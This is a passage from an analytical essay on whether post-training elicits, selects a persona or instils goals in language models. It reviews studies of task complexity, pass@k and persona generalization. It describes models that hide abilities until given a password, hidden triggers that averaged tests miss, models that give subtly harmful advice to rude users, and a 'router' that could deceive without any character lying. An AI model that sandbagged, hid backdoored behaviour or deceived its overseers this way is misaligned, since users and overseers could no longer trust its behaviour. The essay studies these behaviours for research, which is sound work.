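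That drop may not be due to preference fine-tuning. Olmo 3's later training also included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the curves don't separate the stages. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, it also included training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". SmolLM3's training did too. The researchers ran two further tasks to help separate the effect of this test-specific training.

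The result also depends on which checkpoint is used as the base model. The "pre-trained" checkpoint comes from the end of the first training stage, but SmolLM3 then went through another 3.2 trillion tokens of what its developers call mid-training before post-training began. Mid-training could account for part of the drop in complexity, and using the mid-trained model as the base would produce a different curve.

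### What became of the objections

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, gave base models from the Llama and Mistral families supervised fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 examples from LIMA and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the mathematics copy scored 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time. This result weakens the original evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because that evidence consisted largely of such preferences. Raghavendra's later summary, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, also covers preference-based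 training. In it, Raghavendra adds that reinforcement learning makes better use of its examples after supervised fine-tuning, because it can then improve reasoning instead of style.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the target score is part of their definition. A model may need little added information to reach a good score and much more to reach its best one. Their own curves show this pattern, so both sets of results can be correct. But this answer weakens the hypothesis from the claim that models learn almost everything in pretraining to the claim that, on many tasks, they can reach a good score with little added information.

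They treat Lambert as making the same objection, but Lambert's main complaint in Interconnects is that later training changes more than style. For instance, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long reasoning and so do better on other reasoning tests. The restated hypothesis doesn't mention style, so Lambert could accept it. It is less compatible with Lambert's advice to assume, when in doubt, that a model encountered a skill in pretraining, because under the new definition somebody has to produce the short program.

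*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can do after retraining only its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Reasoning tasks such as GSM8K needed more than this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B and got long programs with low scores. Long programs are expected, because in a model with 4,096 internal dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the output layer has about 410 million weights, which take 6.6 billion bits to store. The output-layer test helps show where in the network a change has to happen, but a skill that fails it could still need only a tiny change to an earlier layer.

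### What an upper bound leaves open

Because a 4,358-bit program scores 72.2%, the complexity of reaching that score is at most 4,358 bits. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that the complexity is high, because a better search might find one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining stored examples with stored weights, found no improvement, and say it is unclear whether their curve is close to the true minimum. A supporter of an elicitation account can therefore still claim that the right program hasn't been found, as they could before with the right prompt. But they can now prove a case of elicitation by producing a short program that works.

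Very long programs do not establish this. SmolLM3's base model reached its best GSM8K score with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model, which has 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program could contain a complete replacement for the base model.

Nobody also knows how to estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without any model. The information I(T_δ; θ) therefore has no measured value, and the premise that school mathematics is complex remains a plausible assumption. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how small b and how high δ must be for adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. That is reasonable for drawing curves, but testing the hypothesis requires fixing both numbers beforehand. Otherwise the meaning of "small" could be adjusted to fit the result, as with LIMA's "sufficiently".

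*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is already an assistant, so the result concerns what an assistant contains. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline, since another evaluation that the paper reproduces gives the same model 88.2% before this training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* is more relevant because it starts from models that have only been pretrained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between those models and fully fine-tuned ones.

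### Sampling the base model many times

A test that requires much less compute is to ask the base model the same question repeatedly. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, about 693 samples give an even chance of at least one correct answer.

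Somebody has to pick the correct answer out of these samples, and picking one in a thousand takes about 10 bits for every question. Task complexity counts the program only once, however many questions follow. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger one up to ten yes/no questions per problem, and recovered between 23% and 72% of the gap between them on easier benchmarks. At ten questions each, 1,000 problems would take 10,000 bits, more than twice the length of the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Adapting a base model may therefore take a lot of information even if it occasionally finds the correct answer.

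Researchers have mostly used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models score higher when k is small, but base models overtake them when k is large. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. They concluded that the training made correct answers more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add some.

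A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once when it is sampled many times. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion by requiring correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. On this stricter measure, the trained models' gains held at every k.

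Some of the reported crossovers are also statistically weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 and treats this as evidence that training narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. The test had 30 problems, so the drop is from 20 solved problems to 19.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a crossover, and that marginal result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The limits distort the comparison because base models tend to write longer answers, and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. One model showed no crossover at a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically significant one at 32,000.

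On 1,060 fresh competition problems with the longer limit, Yang confirmed that the base model overtook the trained one as the number of samples, k, grew for two small models, but found no such crossover for two larger ones. Training could have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two problems 14 times in 128, while the trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The losses at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer. In separate runs from one base model, all the reinforcement-learning versions fell behind it at around 200 samples, while the version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead up to 4,096.

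Reinforcement learning has more trouble with problems that the base model never solves, because there is nothing to reinforce when no sample earns a reward. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), it rarely repaired failures that had persisted through 64 samples, and neither more training nor a different reward changed this. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found the same obstacle in small models that could perform every step of a task but never combined them. A modest amount of supervised training on the combinations produced occasional successes, which reinforcement learning then improved on substantially. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning from hard problems can extend the range of problems a model solves, but that the model forgets easier ones in the process.

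So reinforcement learning can sometimes take a model beyond what sampling had found, but this depends heavily on where the model starts. How far this applies to preference fine-tuning is an open question. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 provides no guidance until an answer is right, whereas a reward model can score one wrong answer higher than another.

The measures can also give different results for Qu's models. A model that can do each step but never combines them fails at any practical k. Adding a short program that combines the steps could still show that most of the ability was present.

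### Prompting the base model

Prompts add even less information. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) reports that worked examples and hints about content can bring a base model's answers as close to those of trained assistants as the assistants' answers are to one another. This is good evidence that an assistant's manner can be elicited from a base model, but the hints are about the response being sought, so a full count of the added information must include them.

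A failed prompt is weak evidence that an ability is missing. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities until given a password, so they knew the abilities were there. According to a summary of the paper, prompting recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them for writing code.

### From skills to dispositions

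Preference fine-tuning changes how an assistant tends to behave as well as what it can do. Task complexity applies to a disposition if we can write a scoring function for it. Suppose the inputs are all harmful requests and the scoring function S gives 1 for a refusal. A one-line script that prints "I can't help with that" then scores 100% without any model, so a model contains almost no information about the task. A better test mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and rewards useful answers to the harmless ones. To score well, the program then has to use the model's understanding of harm.

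For flattery, users could state true opinions in half the conversations and false ones in the rest, and S could reward answers that agree with the user every time and are otherwise as good as usual. For an aim, S could measure whether simulated users sign up for a newsletter after conversations on many subjects. A one-sentence instruction might do reasonably well on either task. At 5 bits per token, a 20-token sentence adds 100 bits to the script.

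Readings that low wouldn't favour the elicitation account over its rivals. If a base model's answers come from a mixture of speakers, picking out one who makes up 1% of the mixture takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and picking out a one-in-a-million speaker takes about 20. We should therefore expect short programs under the persona account too. Adding an aim can also take few bits, because the program only has to specify the aim, and the model can plan using abilities it already has. The resulting model might still pursue that aim across situations, as the goal account holds.

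Preference fine-tuning also adds little information, whichever account is right. A judgement between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a million preference pairs would contain at most a million bits of judgements, or 125 kilobytes. The prompts add information too, as do the answers if another model wrote them, but the total is still tiny compared with the size of a model's weights. A small addition can still cause a large change. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that one well-chosen example can rule out every candidate rule except one, and so determine how a model responds to all other inputs.

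Reliability also matters. Refusing 80% of harmful requests and refusing 99.99% are two points on the same curve, so researchers could measure how much added information each requires. But the score is an average over p, so it could miss the kind of hidden trigger that *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* raises as a concern. If the trigger rarely appears among the test inputs, a treacherous model will score almost as well as a trustworthy one.

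### What would count against elicitation

For some material, the information that must be added has a provable lower bound. Raghavendra and colleagues built a test from 100 news events that took place after their base model's training data ended. If the answer to each question could be any of 1,000 equally likely names, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ possible answer sheets, and specifying the right one takes about 997 bits on average, whatever program is used. A model that learns these answers in fine-tuning has learned something new. This argument doesn't apply to skills such as arithmetic, because their answers follow from rules that the model may already have.

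Donoway and colleagues propose a measure for supervised fine-tuning that can give a reading in either direction. As a model trains, they add up the bits needed to encode each correct answer just before the model learns from it. From that total they subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

Here ℓ is the code length of the i-th answer under the model before it trained on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average code length per new answer. The difference is called the excess description length, and it estimates how much the model learned that generalizes to new cases. Random labels give a value near zero because they contain nothing that generalizes.

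Suppose the answers to 100 yes/no questions take 1 bit each to encode until the model improves, and 0.1 bits each afterwards. A model that improves after five examples has an EDL of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits, and one that needs 60 examples has an EDL of 54 bits. The second model would have shown almost no gain if training had stopped at 50 examples. Donoway and colleagues treat a phase in which the EDL per example rises as a sign of teaching, because a model may need examples of many parts of a skill before any of it generalises. *Bits That Count*, the companion study, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes needs only a single example.

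The measure depends on the training algorithm, so a poor choice of learning rate could make an existing ability look newly taught. Learning the answer format also produces an early burst of information, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Because the definition needs correct answers to encode, it does not apply directly to preference judgements.

Researchers can also make task complexity refutable by agreeing in advance on a score, a budget and a set of search methods. Suppose a supporter had predicted that 10 million bits would be enough to bring SmolLM3's base model up to the finished assistant's later GSM8K score of 82.8%. The prediction would have failed, because the best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for the base model, with no limit on length, scored 58.4%. The supporter could still fairly ask how much of the difference came from mid-training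 and from practice on GSM8K problems.

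## Measuring a persona by which behaviours change together

Counting bits can't show whether training selected a character, because a few bits are enough to specify a character, a skill or an aim. Under the persona account, training that changes one behaviour should also change others, because they belong to the same character. To test this, researchers have to measure behaviours that were not in the training data.

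### Habits, styles, traits and characters

If developers train an assistant on dangerous medical advice, all three accounts predict that it will give such advice afterwards. Whether it has a new persona depends on which of its other behaviours have also changed.

| What training changed | Answers on other subjects | Other traits |
|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to one context | No change | No change |
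| A style | New wording, same advice | No change |
| A single trait | Dangerous advice there too | No change |
| A character | Dangerous advice there too | Related traits change as well |

A behavioural definition of "persona" has to separate these four cases. Under one definition that does, training has changed a model's persona if several traits change together, including on subjects outside the training data, and if somebody could have named the combination beforehand from what we know about people or fictional characters. Without the last condition, any mixture of traits would count, since some conceivable character has it.

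Suppose a model becomes sycophantic on every subject but otherwise doesn't change. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) would class this as a sycophantic persona, because it counts any consistent pattern of behaviour that a short phrase can describe. Under the stricter definition, the model has only gained a trait. A supporter of the persona account could reply that this is the same Assistant with one trait strengthened. That may be true, but a model trained to seek approval would look the same, so the sycophancy alone doesn't favour the persona account. It would be evidence for that account if the model also developed other behaviours that accompany sycophancy in people, such as hiding bad news from third parties.

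Some sets of traits appear only in one context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in a multiple-choice personality test. The researchers then added a single made-up word, learned in training, to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. All three scores rose to near the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. The model seems to have two personas that the word switches between.

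*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a less clear case. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who help others. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained assistant did the same in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. The model may have learned a habit triggered by rudeness, or it may have become a spiteful character that hides its spite. A spiteful character should also show spite in other ways, for example by approving of revenge in stories or holding a grudge after an apology.

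### When a model still has the same persona

Training always changes a model somewhat, so researchers who claim that a persona has survived it need a way to measure how much the persona changed. Suppose they score 24 traits before and after training. If sycophancy rises by 3 standard deviations and no other trait changes, the average change is only 0.125 standard deviations, although users would notice the difference. Researchers should report the largest change and the number of traits that changed as well as the average.

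Researchers could then compare these figures with the difference between copies of a model whose training differed only in its random seed, and with the difference between the assistant and the same model playing another character. The persona counts as unchanged if the change is no bigger than the first difference, and as replaced if it is at least as big as the second. Any cutoff in between is a convention, so researchers need to choose it before they see the results.

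### Which traits move together

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured side effects for 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They worked with Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and raised one trait at a time by up to four methods:

- an instruction in the system prompt
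- eight examples in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

Of the methods used, reinforcement learning most resembles preference fine-tuning, although the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. After each run, the researchers measured how far the other 23 traits had moved. On average, these moved about a quarter as much as the trait the run was meant to raise.

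If fine-tuning works like conditioning on evidence about a character, as the persona account holds, then examples should have similar side effects whether the model reads them in a prompt or trains on them. The base model's results fit this prediction well. The two patterns of side effects had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean that they ranked all the effects identically. In the finished assistant, the correlation was only 0.16.

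The side effects also depended on the training method. Those of supervised fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 across different models, but only at 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. If training for spitefulness simply selects a spiteful character, both methods should select much the same one. Hunter and colleagues see this as a challenge to the strong form of PSM. A supporter could reply that 50 written examples convey a tone and a manner as well as a trait, so they point to a more specific character than the score used in reinforcement learning does. Researchers could test this by using supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the model on responses written by the reinforcement-learning version. If the supporter is right, the two versions should have matching side effects.

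Conditioning also implies that, at least under light training, two traits should affect each other roughly equally. If boastfulness and cruelty tend to occur in the same characters, training for either trait should raise the other by a similar amount. The correlation between the effect of training for trait B on trait A and the effect of training for A on B was only 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 under reinforcement learning.

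The researchers also tested whether traits move together in models as they do in people. They had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate from the psychological literature how strongly each pair of traits goes together in humans, then used the estimates to predict the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. The correlation between the predicted and measured side effects was 0.32. In the most striking errors, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology.

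A fair objection is that PSM isn't about the general population. Pretraining text also contains villains, saints and chatbots, and traits may go together differently among them. Researchers could get a better prediction by having the base model write dialogue for thousands of characters, scoring each character on the 24 traits and seeing which traits go together. If those correlations also failed to predict the side effects of training, the persona account would lose its best defence.

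Hunter and colleagues found that models drift in characteristic ways whichever trait they are trained on, and that Qwen3.5-9B drifts towards its base model. Researchers who train a model for one trait and find that five others change need to subtract this drift before they attribute those changes to a persona.

### The persona rate

Mukherjee and colleagues studied one trait at a time across many domains, such as medicine. They sampled a model's answers to questions in each domain, and a judge model classed each answer as showing the persona, not showing it, or being incoherent. Their measure, the persona rate, is the share of answers in a domain that show the persona.

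They used supervised fine-tuning on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba. All five were already assistants, so the experiment shows how training alters an existing persona, not how an assistant first acquires one. Some of the training data contained unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, and the rest contained sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The researchers repeated the training with many settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so that some copies barely learned the behaviour and others learned it almost completely.

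They then compared the persona rate in the training domain, p_ID, with the rate in a domain that the training data didn't cover, p_OOD. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_ID)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2, so it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The intercept α sets the overall level of the behaviour in the new domain. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads there as the model learns it in the training domain.

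This line fitted the pooled runs from all five models well. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was at least 0.9 for all ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice and for all four pairs with sycophancy after legal training. Changing the learning rate, the amount of training or the weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) mostly moved a model along the line. These changes reduced the spread of the behaviour mainly by making the model learn less of it.

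Predicting a model that the line was not fitted to is a harder test. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, for every model and pair of domains. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests with unsafe advice, the predictions were worse than the held-out model's own average would have been. The lowest R² was −6.81, for OLMo 3 with training on sports and testing on cooking, partly because the cooking rates varied so little. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours.

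### A worked prediction

The intercept α is the probit of the rate in the new domain when the rate in the training domain is 50%, because Φ⁻¹(50%) is 0. For example, if earlier models that gave unsafe answers to half of all medical questions also gave them to 31% of questions about home repairs, α would be −0.5. This example is made up, but Mukherjee and colleagues report a slope of 0.63 for this pair of domains when they trained only a model's first three layers.

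If a new model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and the predicted probit for home repairs is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, which corresponds to a rate of 62%. Since the typical error is 10 points, a measured rate of 55% would be consistent with the prediction, but a rate of 20% would count against it as a failure.

When the researchers trained only the last three layers, the slope fell to 0.37. With the same α, the prediction becomes −0.5 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.03, or 49%. At low medical rates, though, the lower slope predicts more spread. If the medical rate were 10%, the same formulas would give 10% for training the first layers and 17% for training the last.

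### Which layers are trained

For unsafe advice, the slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Because slopes alone can mislead, Mukherjee and colleagues also matched runs with almost the same rate in the training domain. Training the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the rate in other domains by a median of only 2 points over all the matched runs, but by 28 points where both runs had a training-domain rate of at least 50%.

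Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as frequent in new domains as in the training domain, whichever layers were trained. Training on a single domain therefore produced the hard case described earlier, a model that is sycophantic everywhere. The experiment did not measure whether any other trait changed along with sycophancy.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend from early layers to late ones. So the layers where steering most easily brings out unsafe advice are not the layers where training makes it spread furthest. They do not determine why.

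### What the line says about characters

The line describes how one trait spreads across subjects, but similar lines also appear in tasks that don't involve a persona. Earlier researchers found them in classifier accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and again found roughly straight lines whose slopes were lower for later layers. A good fit therefore can't by itself be evidence of a persona.

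A good fit also doesn't show whether training changed one character or swapped it for another. Suppose a model plays either a safe character or an unsafe one, and the unsafe one gives dangerous answers to all medical questions and half of those about home repairs. As training makes the unsafe character more common, the rate of dangerous answers about home repairs stays at half the medical rate. For medical rates of 2%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%, plotting the two rates against each other as probits gives a curve, but a straight line still fits the points with an R² of 0.94 and a slope of 0.57. A gradual increase in one trait would give an exactly straight line if the questions' thresholds for an unsafe answer followed a bell curve. Researchers could distinguish the two at the highest medical rates, where a swap between characters would keep the home-repair rate below 50%.

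The rate depends on the instructions to the judge. On about 547,000 answers about medicine and home repairs, the judge classed 25.4% as unsafe under the study's own instructions and 4.3% as misaligned under the rubric from the original work on emergent misalignment. The slopes were similar under both sets of instructions. A prediction of the level of a persona rate therefore has to specify the judge and its instructions.

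### Persona effects through the stages of training

Mukherjee and colleagues used only supervised training. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the *LIMA* team) followed three model families, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through both supervised and preference training. Each family has published versions from before any fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and at the end of training.

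The researchers gave each version a short description of a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", and asked it to choose between two options. They then changed one attribute of the person and measured how far this moved the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first option's probability to the second's. They did this for 57 attributes, including age, country, religious belief and sleep quality.

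The simplest change a stage of training could make is to multiply all these effects by the same number. For instance, if describing someone as a risk-taker used to raise the log odds of the riskier option by 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.8, the description now raises them by 0.9. If the odds are even without the description, the probability of the riskier option with it goes from 62% before training to 71% after. The table gives the error that remains after fitting the best single multiplier, as a share of the error from predicting no change.

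| Stage | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 63% | 97% | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 31% | 27% | 22% |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the effects unevenly. In OLMo 3 it strengthened most of them but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of question. DPO came much closer to strengthening all the effects together, and in OLMo 3 it made them 1.8 times as large on average. The two stages changed the effects in OLMo 3 by similar amounts, so the difference isn't just because DPO changed less. The last stage of training, after DPO, changed the effects very little.

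This is some of the most direct evidence on what the preference stage does to personas, and it suggests that the stage mostly amplifies distinctions the model already makes. That is consistent with both the elicitation account and the persona account. But a general increase in the model's confidence could also explain the result, because it would multiply all the model's log odds by one number. Comparing the multiplier for persona effects with the multiplier for ordinary changes to a question, such as a higher price for one option, would show whether the stage amplifies persona effects differently from other effects.

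The study also covers only characters described in a prompt, not the default persona, which is the character a model shows when nobody assigns it a role. Training could greatly change the default persona while barely changing responses to such prompts. Researchers could check this by scoring the default persona's traits at each stage, since the versions are public. The models in the study had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their answers were forced choices between two letters.

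### How much a description of the character leaves out

Even if training selects a character, that character may not explain everything the system does. *The persona selection model* calls this the question of how exhaustive PSM is, and asks whether someone who fully understood the Assistant would ever be surprised by the AI's behaviour. Surprise is measurable, so we could test this experimentally. No study appears to have carried out in full the experiment proposed below.

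Researchers would first write a description of the Assistant's values, beliefs and manner. They would then ask a predictor, either a person or another model, to give probabilities for what the assistant will do in new situations. A predictor's surprise at an outcome to which it gave probability q is −log₂ q bits. The unexplained share of behaviour would be

U = (L_desc − L_repeat) / (L_none − L_repeat)

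L_none is a predictor's average surprise without the description, and L_desc is its average surprise with it. L_repeat is the average surprise of a predictor that has already seen the assistant face the same situation many times, which accounts for the randomness in the assistant's answers. If the three values are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 bits, U is (0.4 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2) = 0.25, so the description leaves unexplained 25% of the surprise that isn't due to randomness.

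A sufficiently long description could list every situation and the assistant's response to it, which would make U zero for any system. The description therefore needs a length limit and should mention only things one could say of a character. It would be useful to compare the description with an equally long list of the assistant's past choices. If the list predicted new behaviour better, describing the assistant as a character would not be helping prediction. A high U would also need checking, because the description may be poor or the predictor may use it badly.

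*The Quine Test* (2026) comes close to this design. A model describes its own values, personality and way of deciding in a set number of words. A model with that description in its system prompt is then tested on which of two options it chooses. In another version, a model writes the description from a list of 90 observed choices. Single choices between two options are easy to score, but they would reveal little about aims that emerge only over a long task.

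### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

*The persona selection model* describes several views of what might be hidden in U. On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in an internet meme, the underlying language model has its own aims and merely plays the Assistant. On the operating-system view, the language model is like a neutral simulation engine, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. On the router view, which lies between these two, training has added a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears, like the one that switches personas when a user seems bored.

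On the operating-system view, U should be small everywhere, apart from mistakes due to limited ability. On the shoggoth view, U could be small in ordinary conversations but large in rare situations where the underlying model has something to gain. Researchers would therefore have to report U separately for unusual, high-stakes situations, because an average over ordinary conversations would leave them out. On the router view, each stretch of behaviour would look like some character, but a description of the Assistant wouldn't predict the switches between characters.

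Marks and colleagues give an example of how a router could deceive people even though no character lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know what happened, whenever the Olympics come up.

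We can distinguish these possibilities by looking at which behaviours change together. Bob's gaps in knowledge occur together, so a model that has switched to Bob should also be unable to name the winner of the 2022 World Cup if asked in the same message. A lying Alice would name the winner and claim ignorance only about the Olympics.

### The coin flip

One observation in *The persona selection model* is hard to explain if fine-tuning affects only what the Assistant says. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in which the user offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a 7 with two dice, one of the tasks Claude most prefers. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off after the user flips the coin, just before the result.

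Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping which task went with heads, and the preferred outcome was still much more likely. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%, so some part of the later training caused the effect, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was preference training.

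A pure text predictor should treat the coin as fair, and the Assistant's character can't affect a coin that the user flips. But each view can explain the result. On the shoggoth view, the language model has taken on preferences like the Assistant's and acts on them. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. They don't think such observations help much in choosing between the views.

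They report another observation that counts against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued with lines of code. Outside conversations, the model usually behaves much like a base model and shows no sign of a lasting aim.

There may also be a simpler explanation for the coin. Claude avoids extremely harmful text even outside conversations. When the researchers gave it the first lines of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject. It may likewise avoid "tails" because the poisoning program would come next. To test this, researchers could replace the harmful task with a merely tedious one. If the coin still favoured the preferred task, avoidance of harm could not be the reason. They could also use a system prompt to assign a character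 with the opposite preferences. If traits leak from whichever character is active, the coin should now favour the other task.

### Readings that would count against the persona account

The clearest evidence against the persona account would be a trait that changes alone when it normally changes with others. If a model trained on unsafe medical advice gave unsafe advice on every subject but was otherwise as honest, kind and law-abiding as before, training would have altered a trait without selecting a different character. To show that the other traits had not changed, researchers would need tests sensitive enough to detect such changes, for example tests that detect them when a system prompt assigns a malicious character.

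Traits could also change in a combination that no known character has. The cooperative models that cared less about users come close to this, but someone could still describe them as a familiar character, the yes-man who does what he is told and doesn't care who gets hurt. The result would count as a failure of the persona account only if its supporters had named a different character beforehand.

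Arbitrary quirks are a further problem. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, also using supervised fine-tuning, trained Kimi K2.6 on stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the model mentioned the helpful characters' animal in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. No familiar type of person responds to a prohibition by talking about bees, and the stories were about humans, so they gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. *Story Imprinting* concludes that these results complicate PSM.

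The same experiment also supports part of the persona account. The Assistant took on quirks mainly from characters who resembled it, and when a system prompt made it dismissive, it switched to the animal associated with the dismissive characters. It copied characters linked to elite universities more than otherwise identical characters linked to less prestigious ones (50% against 22%). The model seems to represent the Assistant as one character among many, in line with PSM. But training can attach almost any habit to that character, so finding a habit in the Assistant doesn't show that a character with that habit existed in the base model.

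## Measuring goals by what changes when circumstances change

If training can attach almost any habit to the Assistant, a habit isn't evidence of a goal. An assistant that praises every essay may be seeking the user's approval, or it may only have learned to praise essays. The difference appears only when circumstances change. If a user makes clear that praise annoys her, an assistant that seeks approval should stop praising, while one that has only learned the habit should continue.

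### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

If a prompt tells an assistant to maximise an investment fund's profits and the assistant does so persistently, this shows that it can pursue a goal it is given, but not that it has any goal when the prompt mentions none. The goal account is about objectives that training has put into the weights. These objectives should affect behaviour even when nobody mentions them.

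The elicitation and persona accounts both predict that a trained assistant will follow instructions. A supporter of the goal account could explain the same behavior by saying that training instilled the goal of doing what the prompt asks, and that may be right, so the behavior doesn't help to choose between the accounts. Several of the best-known measures of goal-directedness cover only goals stated in the prompt, and anyone who cites a measure for or against the goal account needs to check whether it has this limit.

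### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system is goal-directed towards that function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it optimises the function.

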